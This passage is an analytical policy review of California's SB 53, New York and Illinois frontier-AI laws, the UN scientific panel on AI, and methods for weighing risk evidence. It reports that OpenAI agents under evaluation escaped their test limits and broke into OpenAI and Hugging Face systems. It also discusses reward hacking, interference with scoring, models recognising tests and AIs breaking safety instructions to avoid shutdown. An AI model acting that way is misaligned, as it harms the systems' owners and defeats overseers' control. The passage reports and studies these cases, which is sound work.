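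Much of SB 53, however, came from SB 1047, which already had safety protocols, the threshold of 10^26 operations, audits, whistleblower protections, a duty to report safety incidents and CalCompute. The report treated public funding for computing as outside its scope and didn't recommend CalCompute. This also avoided a conflict of interest, because the law requires reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California, which supported the bill and employs Chayes and several of her co-authors.

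The report had the most influence on more modest provisions. Both developers and the public, including users, can report incidents, as the report recommended. The July bill required the Attorney General to consider the three practical tests that the report proposed for thresholds: how early a company can know that it is covered, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The committee credited the report with the idea of publishing a report for each model. The report's warning about models that deceive their overseers helped the committee justify rules on models that companies use only internally.

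The report probably mattered more as political cover. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but so does SB 53, and its revenue test makes it narrower still. The main change was that SB 53 dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the mandatory shutdown capability, the state board and the penalties for harm. Wiener had good reason to drop them whatever the professors wrote, because Newsom could veto a second bill. The report let Newsom sign a law on the subject without seeming to reverse himself, and let Wiener present a weaker bill as the experts' advice. Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation".

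Without the working group, California would quite likely still have passed a transparency law in 2025 or 2026, though it might have taken longer and left out the channel for public reports. It seems less likely that a different report would have saved the tougher provisions, since the July committee cited this one in support of audits and the legislature still removed them.

### The law since January 2026

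SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies must post their frameworks and model reports online, but they send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, as are the Attorney General's first report on whistleblowers and the Department of Technology's first recommendations. Until then, outsiders have no official count of incidents to compare with companies' own announcements.

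The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a cyber test, shows how narrow the law's definition of an incident is. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents might fit that description, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise. A rule that included near misses would have clearly covered the break-in. The working group had noted that monitoring in other industries reveals near misses, but it also advised starting with a narrow definition.

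California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). SB 53 doesn't require adequate safeguards, so to win under that law alone, the state would have to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework, misled the public, or failed to publish or report something it was required to. SB 1047 would have been a more natural basis for the complaint, because it would have required reasonable measures to prevent critical harm.

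### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also required independent audits and protected contractors who reported dangers. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is much closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that this version applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, while California allows 15 days.

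Illinois adopted the kind of audit requirement that California dropped. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, two years before California's would have begun.

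The New York and Illinois laws are parallel measures, and neither state needed the California report for the idea. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in both states were already considering bills with published safety protocols and annual audits. Illinois may also have less trouble finding auditors than California's legislators expected, because the White House's deadline for hiring outside auditors, at the end of December 2026, falls three years before California's audit requirement would have begun.

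## The UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 to 2026

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve for three years and must publish a report every year. They work for all UN member states, including the many that neither build frontier models nor employ anyone who could test one. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and, on 21 September, a brief about the break-in at Hugging Face. Much of the criticism has been about who pays for the panel and who employs its members.

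### What the negotiators left open

Tony Oweke negotiated for 134 developing countries and now works for an American think tank. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he recalled that governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI. They also could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution without settling how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The intergovernmental panels on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

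One advantage of having no plenary is that governments cannot delay the AI panel's text as they can the climate panel's summaries. But the panel and the UN's staff also had no agreed rules for dealing with members who had a stake in AI companies.

Governments got only part of what they wanted for the secretariat. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the digital office, coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle its logistics, fundraising and communications, according to the credits in the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Other UN bodies supplied nine rapporteurs. The United Nations University supplied three people to help with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration.

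The panel's independence from industry was also a concern. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, told the General Assembly that independence had been contentious in the negotiations because poorer countries know what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect. Her remarks are in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript that may contain errors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended an expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and separate advisory councils for companies and civil society. Working groups could have included up to three people with industry ties. The Assembly later appointed several people whom the rule for the expert committee would have excluded.

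### Forty names and a vote

UN Secretary-General António Guterres published his list of 40 nominees in early February 2026. The Assembly had about a week to consider them, which left little time to check for conflicts of interest. UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reported that agreement might be hard to reach, given the members' diversity and the tensions between their countries. Gill replied that scientists had worked together during the Cold War.

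The General Assembly approved the list of panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Guterres promised that the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). Despite the American vote, two members are American: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. China and Germany also have two members each, and no other country has more than one.

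Most of the panel's 40 members are professors. The panel elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs.

### Four months of drafting

The panel first met on 3 March and had to publish by the start of July. Each member joined one of seven working groups, choosing the one where they thought they could contribute most. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. In April the whole panel spent three days in Madrid discussing the report's structure. Volunteers from each group then formed an editorial team that met weekly and made the urgent decisions. By the end, the panel had held more than 60 online meetings, and most members were attending two or three a week.

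The working groups correspond to the report's seven domains. The table gives the approximate length of each domain's section.

| Domain | Pages |
|---|---|
| The science of AI and where it is heading | 4 |
| Uses in science, health, education and agriculture | 2 |
| The economy | 1 |
| Security, systems and the environment | 3 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 |
| Culture, wellbeing, autonomy and child safety | 2 |
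| Management, governance and reliability | 3 |

The panel seems to have had little outside review. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts. Drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, go to dozens of outside organisations. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced that several members of its community had contributed to the UN report, but the report lists only panel members and UN staff in its credits.

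Ressa described Bengio's other report as an important source for the panel. Using it saved time, but agreement between the two reports about loss of control is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Consensus and disagreement

The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its report records no dissents, but has a general disclaimer that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

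Ressa told the Assembly that any member could challenge wording or register that they could not support it, and that dissent stayed visible. It may have been visible to members, who could follow each other's drafts, but outside readers cannot find out which findings were disputed or how many members had doubts. She also said that 40 scientists who have to agree will "build toward the center", so governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If so, some members were more worried than the text suggests. Others may have been less worried, and presumably they also had to compromise on wording.

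Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made this one of their main complaints a week after publication. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that experts from so many disciplines and regions ought to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can show governments where experts disagree.

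The panel's report cites an American finding that employment fell by about 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because the studies covered different groups of workers and probably used different methods. A finance minister would want to know whether the panel's members discussed that possibility.

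### What the panel found about risk

On the page for its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns mainly that current safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's growing abilities. Sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse are already circulating more often, and they mostly harm women and children. The panel also links sycophantic chatbots, which reinforce what users believe whether or not it is true, to several severe mental health incidents, some fatal.

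The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Advanced AI might help novices carry out biological or cyber-attacks. People might also fail to control highly autonomous systems, and the panel found no reliable methods for controlling them. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. In a United Nations press release, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement has the same weakness as British officials' statement in 2023 that they could not rule out an existential threat, because it doesn't tell a government how likely the harm is.

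The panel's account of why testing falls short is more useful. Besides familiar problems, such as companies testing their own models and models recognising when they are being tested, the panel found that models outgrow tests quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and it has risen considerably since the report came out. Researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest, but outsiders cannot check a closed model this way unless the company gives them deeper access.

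The panel pays much more attention than most other commissioned reports to countries that use AI but do not develop it. It found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The panel says safeguards may also miss local kinds of crime, such as a fraud in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms in local languages. It cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions on AI governance.

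This perspective also changes the argument about open-weight models. Gladstone AI had wanted to ban publishing powerful weights, and the French commission had wanted to support open models. The UN panel pointed out that a country with downloadable weights can keep sensitive data at home and that the developer can't cut off its access. But the developer can't stop misuse either. According to the panel, developers of closed models have the most power to prevent misuse, though even that is "currently insufficient". The panel took no side, but its report would help a small country understand the choice.

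### The definition and the priorities

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio objected to the panel's definition of AI. The panel wrote that AI systems are machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", inferring from inputs how to produce outputs. The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", but the OECD later dropped "human-defined", and the panel's version does not mention objectives. Salvaggio argued that each revision made the people who build these systems a little harder to see, and that policymakers would copy the omission.

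Salvaggio has a point about the definition's wording, since lawmakers do borrow definitions from international bodies. The body of the report is better. He himself quotes a passage in which the panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and the panel's complaints about concentration are about particular companies and countries. The next edition could easily correct the definition by adding the developers.

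The Umeå researchers complained that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gave less space to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The way the report divides its space doesn't really support this complaint. Security gets about as many pages as human rights, and the chapter of general findings has more sections on concentration and unequal access than on dangerous models. The criticism fits the executive summary better and the September brief much better. The researchers were also right that the panel never explained how it chose its priorities.

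They also thought the panel gave too much attention to untested governance schemes and neglected laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. They feared this would encourage governments to intervene at their own discretion. Their example was an American export-control directive that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The directive came before the report, so it illustrates the danger but is not evidence that the panel contributes to it.

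### The dialogue in Geneva

Guterres introduced the report to journalists on 1 July, with the co-chairs joining by video, according to UN Transcripts. Five days later the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, chaired by Estonia and El Salvador. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups had two days to discuss how to regulate AI (UN News, 2026). The panel intended its report for the dialogue's participants, but delegations had little time to absorb a document with 386 references.

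El Salvador had explained to the Assembly in June that the panel supplies evidence and the dialogue considers what that evidence means for policy. Many governments wanted more. Uruguay, speaking for developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". The Philippines also wanted specific recommendations, but the mandate forbids the panel to prescribe policy. Delegates in Geneva could use the report as a common starting point, but it gave them no proposals to accept or reject. There appears to be no documented uptake of its findings so far, which is unsurprising after five months.

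The panel came closest to a recommendation when it wrote that shared financing, including a Global Fund on AI that Guterres had proposed, "may help" countries that cannot afford to develop AI. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objected that such a fund would not end dependence, because a country's own data centres may still run on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI models. The article calls the fund the panel's proposed response, which overstates a passing remark. Still, it is awkward that an independent panel favourably mentioned the Secretary-General's proposal while his envoy was coordinating its secretariat.

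### A fast brief on one incident

The resolution also allows the panel to write short briefs on particular themes. In June 2026 the EU asked how the panel would respond to events between annual reports, and suggested topics including cybersecurity, children and jobs. The panel's first brief covered an incident involving AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. Between May and July 2026, the agents bypassed their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing the individual steps.

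The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research. The panel did not do its own investigation of the break-in. Using these sources is better than relying on OpenAI alone, because Hugging Face was the victim and had no reason to protect OpenAI. But OpenAI presumably held most of the records of what its agents did, so the other accounts must have depended partly on OpenAI.

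The brief's main conclusion is that three conditions for loss of control occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel blamed the first condition partly on training. Developers reward a model for high scores, and it may learn to get them by exploiting loopholes in the task or interfering with the scoring. Greater ability can help it find loopholes and hide what it has done. The panel also argued that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

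The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It added that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones. Both positions are reasonable, since one incident can show that something is possible but is very weak evidence of how often it will happen. In its less restrained press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

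The brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous systems, for example by reporting incidents and having outsiders check the systems. It presents these practices as options and makes no recommendations.

The panel released the brief about two months after the break-in by doing less checking. It published an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions at the same address. UN officials did not review or approve the findings, which protects the panel's independence but removes a check. The press release also shows signs of hurry, printing one sentence of a panel member's quotation twice. A slower, better-edited brief would have missed the General Assembly, which had brought world leaders to New York that week, and the Security Council meeting on AI that Bengio attended two days after publication.

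Three of the Umeå researchers wrote about the panel again in October. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the system had done what OpenAI built it to do. OpenAI had given its agents a fixed goal and removed the legitimate ways to reach it, they said, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They wrote that by treating the break-in mainly as a fault in the model, the panel shifted blame away from the company and neglected the ordinary remedy of legal liability.

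The critics also pointed out that the panel broke its own rule on language. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Later it describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group, which attributes a motive to them. The critics also argued that the text agents write reflects only what is plausible given their training and the situation. That may be true, but an overseer can still use the text to predict what an agent will do next.

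The argument about blame is partly about the meaning of "misalignment". The panel uses the word only to mean that an agent acts against its developer's intentions, which can happen even when the agent does exactly what its training led it to do. The panel also acknowledged in its press release that the default interpretation was a lapse in basic cybersecurity. On liability, it found that courts would struggle with causation and with losses too large for one company to pay. Evidence about misalignment could help a court. California argues in its suit against OpenAI that the break-in was foreseeable, and a record of similar behaviour by earlier agents would support that claim.

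### Who pays, and who employs the members

The report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the founder of eBay set up, for money or support in kind. It gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this support was not evidence of capture, but they found it awkward that three rich governments and a fund with technology money behind it were paying for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power.

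The members' jobs raise a more direct problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page shows that four of them work for large American technology companies:

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta |
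| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist at Salesforce, and a Stanford professor |

Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic. The panel that assessed the break-in therefore included employees of OpenAI's competitors and of one of its main investors. The press release doesn't mention whether any of them stepped aside. Only four of the 40 members are company employees, but the panel works by consensus and any member can challenge a sentence, so each has more influence than a single vote would give. AI companies can only review drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, whereas their employees help write the panel's assessments.

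Some members also have ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for the Japanese cabinet, and Japan is one of the donors. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Every member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The promise is useful, but an adviser usually knows without being told what his government would like to read.

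The EU raised the question of company ties in June, asking what the panel did in practice about conflicts of interest. Ressa answered that the panel had a balanced membership, that members served as individuals and drafted collectively, and that they would keep engaging with every region. She did not mention declarations of interest or any rule on when members should leave a discussion.

Unusually, Bengio co-chairs the panel while also chairing the *International AI Safety Report* and serving as co-president of LawZero. The brief's argument that current training can produce agents with goals of their own also supports funding the kind of work LawZero does. He held these views before he founded LawZero, so it would be unfair to attribute them to the organisation.

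*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines Yoshua Bengio's roles in Britain. In April 2025 Britain gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, without competition, citing "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British funding programme that supports a LawZero project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may have proper rules of its own, but argues, using two ministerial answers in the House of Lords, that nobody appears to check how the roles fit together. Such a check would also have to cover Bengio's seat on the UN panel.

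On 25 September, four days after the brief appeared, the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). The investigation reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline presents the UN's response as an admission, but acknowledging conflicts does not mean accepting that they changed the text. The UN could hardly have denied the conflicts, since its own published list included Microsoft and Google employees. A donor's investment is also a more distant interest than a member's salary. The brief was embarrassing for OpenAI, which counts against the idea that donors had softened it, although the Umeå researchers thought it treated the company leniently.

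The Umeå researchers' July article also proposed five changes:

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how the panel weighs evidence, sets priorities and decides when members disagree | The panel | Describes its working groups, not its threshold for consensus |
| Publish records of its deliberations and its replies to experts | The panel | Co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year |
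| Show competing views, with graded confidence | The panel | A general disclaimer |
| Publish members' interests and donors' amounts and conditions; create a conflicts committee with recusal rules | Member states and the UN Secretariat | Employers and donors named, but no amounts |
| Pool the funding and separate the secretariat from the digital office | Member states and the UN Secretariat | Four donors; the digital office coordinates |

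The third proposal would cost almost nothing. The second could backfire, because a scientist from an authoritarian country might speak less freely if officials at home could read the minutes. The panel could avoid this by publishing objections without names.

The researchers also criticised the panel for warning that AI developers assess themselves and then relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The criticism is partly fair. The panel's chart of test scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that does not build models, but tests of this kind still depend on access that companies grant. The panel didn't explain how it had allowed for this dependence.

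The critics also have relevant ties. Virginia Dignum, one of the Umeå authors, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Their laboratory receives EU grants, and their first example of existing rules the panel should have built on was the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press, which published both of their articles, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The July article discloses these ties at the end. Oweke had helped negotiate the resolution he was assessing.

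The panel's first full annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel will have had most of a year to write it, instead of four months.

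## What counts as evidence in these reports

The UN panel and the other six bodies worried most about harms that had not happened yet, such as a pandemic that a terrorist might start with an AI model's help. They could not count the victims of such harms, so they based their arguments on interviews, published research, comparisons with older industries, and tests of existing models.

Several things would have to go wrong for such a pandemic to happen. A model would have to know enough to help, and a person with little training would have to want to make a virus and turn that help into a working one. The company's safeguards, the police and the health system would also all have to fail. Readers often mistake evidence about one of these steps for evidence about all of them together.

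### What each kind of evidence can establish

Direct tests cover the early steps best. Britain's virus study measured whether novices wrote feasible laboratory instructions with a model's help, and a positive result like that is hard to dispute. A negative result is weaker evidence, because other people may get more help from the same model, or the model may have detected that it was being tested. Tests also can't show how many people would try to misuse a model, or what models will do two years from now.

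Published research has a wider scope, and outsiders can check it, but reviewers can only weigh what someone chose to study and publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on the causes, so other developers could not learn from them. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly test whether a model insults an ethnic group, but detecting subtler bias in the associations it makes takes much more work.

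Interviews with employees can reveal unpublished problems, such as weak security or rushed testing. Officials can follow up a claim about current practice by asking for an inspection. But when an employee predicts a catastrophe, an ordinary interview shows only what the employee believes, not whether their predictions are usually right.

Historical comparisons are most useful for the last steps, where companies and governments have to respond in time. The tobacco history in the California report shows that an industry can hide a danger, but it doesn't show how likely AI companies are to do so.

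Casper and colleagues also use history. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record had led engineers to neglect warnings. But a machine with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight still has a 39% chance of completing nine flights safely. For the same reason, one year without an AI catastrophe counted only slightly against Gladstone's estimates.

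### Structured expert elicitation

None of this gives a probability for the whole chain. Some analysts fill the gaps by asking experts for estimates under a fixed procedure. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the core principles of such procedures date from the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, and in 1991 Cooke added a way to weight experts by their performance. Analysts have since used these procedures to study reactor accidents and melting ice sheets.

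A full procedure has six steps:

1. **Selection.** The organisers choose experts with different knowledge and record how they chose them.
2. **Precise questions.** Each question has a date and a measurable outcome. "Will AI cause a disaster?" is useless. "Will a cyber-attack carried out mainly by AI agents cut off electricity to 100,000 people for a day during 2027?" has an answer that everyone will be able to check.
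3. **Separate estimates.** Experts answer alone and write down their reasons, so that the most senior person doesn't set the number for the others.
4. **Discussion.** The organisers show the group its answers and concentrate on the disagreements, which often turn out to come from different readings of the question.
5. **Revision.** Each expert answers again in private. Nobody has to change an answer or agree with the rest.
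6. **Scoring.** The experts also answer questions whose answers the organisers know and they don't. Someone who gives twenty ranges and claims 90% confidence in each should be right about eighteen times. Good scorers then count for more in the pooled result.

The scoring step most clearly separates this procedure from a survey, but it is the hardest step to carry out for AI because the test questions need to resemble the real one, and no expert has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Organisers could instead ask about cyber-attacks or the next year's AI test results, and hope that skill at predicting those carries over.

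None of the seven reports seems to have applied all six steps to its main risks. The 4 to 20 percent estimates in the Gladstone report came from asking a handful of people a vague question.

### The same answers, four different results

Suppose five experts answer the question about the power cut with 1%, 2%, 2%, 10% and 40%, and the officials have to combine the answers. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is their sum divided by five. Some forecasters prefer to turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability, which reduces the effect of one high answer. Suppose also that scoring gives three quarters of the weight to one of the experts who said 2%, a quarter to the one who said 10%, and none to the others.

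Now suppose that the expert who said 40% brings two colleagues who agree with her and score just as badly on the test questions.

| Method | Five experts | Seven experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 10% |
| Weighted by score | 4% | 4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5% | 9% |
| Mean | 11% | 19% |

Two extra invitations multiplied the median by five, although nobody had learned anything new about power grids.

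The choice of method can also settle a policy question. For example, a rule that cost $3 billion a year and halved the chance of a $100 billion disaster would pay for itself if the yearly chance of that disaster without the rule were above 6%. With five experts, only the mean justifies the rule. With seven, every method does except weighting by score. The mean is a reasonable choice if any of the experts might be right and officials can't tell which. If they suspect that the 40% is a mistake, the median is safer. Either way, they should choose the method before they see the answers.

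### Nine experts on cyber-attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks a cyber-attack into risk factors, such as how many groups attempt it and how often they succeed. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each factor would change as AI models solved harder benchmark tasks.

They followed a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes. Each expert first studies the risk model alone and writes down an estimate with a reason for it. After a group discussion of trends and disagreements, everyone makes a second estimate, and the researchers combine those. The stages include no scoring against known answers.

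For every combination of factor and benchmark level, the experts gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. This method reduces overconfidence, but it is hard work. One model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, had ten factors and five benchmark levels, so each expert had to make 50 judgements, a total of 200 numbers, in a single round.

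The link to benchmarks is the best part of the design. When a new model solves a harder task, analysts can look up the estimates for that level without assembling the experts again. The design also has two weaknesses. The nine experts were a convenience sample, chosen because the researchers could easily reach them. The model also multiplies ten factors, so if each is 10% too high, the result is about 2.6 times the correct value.

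A larger and more varied panel would be hard to recruit. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that experts are scarce, that few understand both AI development and a field such as virology, and that the procedures are expensive. One proposal is to use language models as simulated experts, and *Scalable Delphi* tries to test that idea rigorously. It notes that in an earlier study the models' ratings agreed only moderately with people's and leaned positive. A government that used this method would be relying on AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are, so it would at least want human experts to check a sample of the estimates.

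### Confidence and likelihood

Writers who can't give a number can still grade their claims. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and combines ratings of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and of the agreement among experts (low, medium or high). The likelihood scale assigns fixed phrases to ranges of probability, such as "unlikely" for at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%. The IPCC uses these phrases only where it can defend a probability.

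An assessment made with "low confidence" rests on limited knowledge, which does not mean the event is "unlikely." When British officials wrote in 2023 that they could not rule out an existential threat from AI, they were expressing low confidence, not estimating a probability.

None of the seven reports seems to apply the IPCC's scheme. The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest, in a table on cyber-attacks whose wording varies with the evidence. The Umeå researchers asked the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to grade its confidence. The panel did list a few subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including jobs, productivity and biological weapons. On biological weapons, it wrote that AI is steadily lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Under the IPCC's scheme, the panel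 might have expressed high confidence in the direction of the risk and low confidence in its size, which a health minister could use more easily than the panel's prose description.

Graded language might lead a busy official to ignore loss of control, because most grades on that subject would be "low confidence".

### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* both describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to act well, but, in the panel's words, "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Waiting is most dangerous when a mistake is permanent, for example when a company publishes the weights of a model that later turns out to be dangerous.

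Acting early can also go wrong. Compute thresholds go out of date, a ban may drive developers abroad, and a badly chosen safety test may reassure people who ought to worry. Elected politicians have reason to wait even when the expected benefits of an early rule outweigh its drawbacks, because the drawbacks are often obvious at once and a prevented disaster goes unseen.

Governments can sometimes avoid the choice by taking a step that is cheap, reversible and informative. Much of the argument about "evidence-based AI policy" is about how much such steps can achieve.

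### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that waits for evidence will wait too long, because the available evidence is biased and the companies facing regulation help to produce it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

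They list fifteen such measures, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government AI institute. They hoped that letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors would push companies to match the best practice, but none of the seven jurisdictions they examined allowed this.

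The distinction between the two kinds of rule is useful, and the California law has since followed much of the list. But Casper and colleagues dismiss the costs too easily. They call the harm from making a few extra companies file paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for a register but less so for the kind of annual outside audit that California's legislators dropped. The companies would also write most of the documents, and their lawyers would review every sentence. Incident reports would give no useful warning of a harm that no smaller incidents preceded.

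Casper and colleagues also place recent remarks about AI regulation next to old ones from the tobacco and climate debates and challenge readers to tell them apart. The resemblance is striking, but people also ask for proof, rightly, when an alarm is false.

Bommasani and sixteen others made the best-known academic case for evidence-based AI policy in 2024. They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", and they proposed milestones such as a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues objected that the milestones were so vague that existing work arguably already met them.

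The same seventeen people and three others, including two of the three leaders of the California working group, published a successor in *Science* in 2025, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. It covers how evidence should inform policy, what evidence exists now, and how policy can speed up the production of more. To produce more evidence, it proposes, among other measures, testing models before release, disclosing more about safety practices, monitoring harms after release and protecting outside researchers, nearly all of which are on Casper's list.

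The two camps therefore disagree much less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and Casper both helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*. They still disagree about how much evidence should be required for rules that are hard to undo, such as licences and bans. A "high evidentiary standard" is sensible for such rules, but a legislator can't tell from the phrase when the evidence has met it. The phrase also implies that inaction is easy to undo, but allowing a company to publish a model's weights is about as hard to undo as any policy decision.

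Other sceptics want more evidence before governments act. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should keep existing rules until they understood the marginal risk of AI over older computer systems. He thought the discussion still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". Marginal risk is the right quantity to measure, but measuring it requires access that AI companies control, and his firm invests in such companies. His description is now a poor one for cyber-attacks, because OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. It still fits mass-casualty weapons fairly well, because nobody has documented an attack that succeeded because of AI.

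In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the use of probabilities. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions", they wrote about the risks of human-level AI. This is a strong objection to any probability of extinction, however carefully it was elicited, because there are no past outcomes to score it against. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of ransomware attacks, which happen often enough for people to check the forecasts. Despite his doubts about the numbers, Narayanan also signed the *Science* article calling for governments to collect better evidence.

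### Where "four to seven months" comes from

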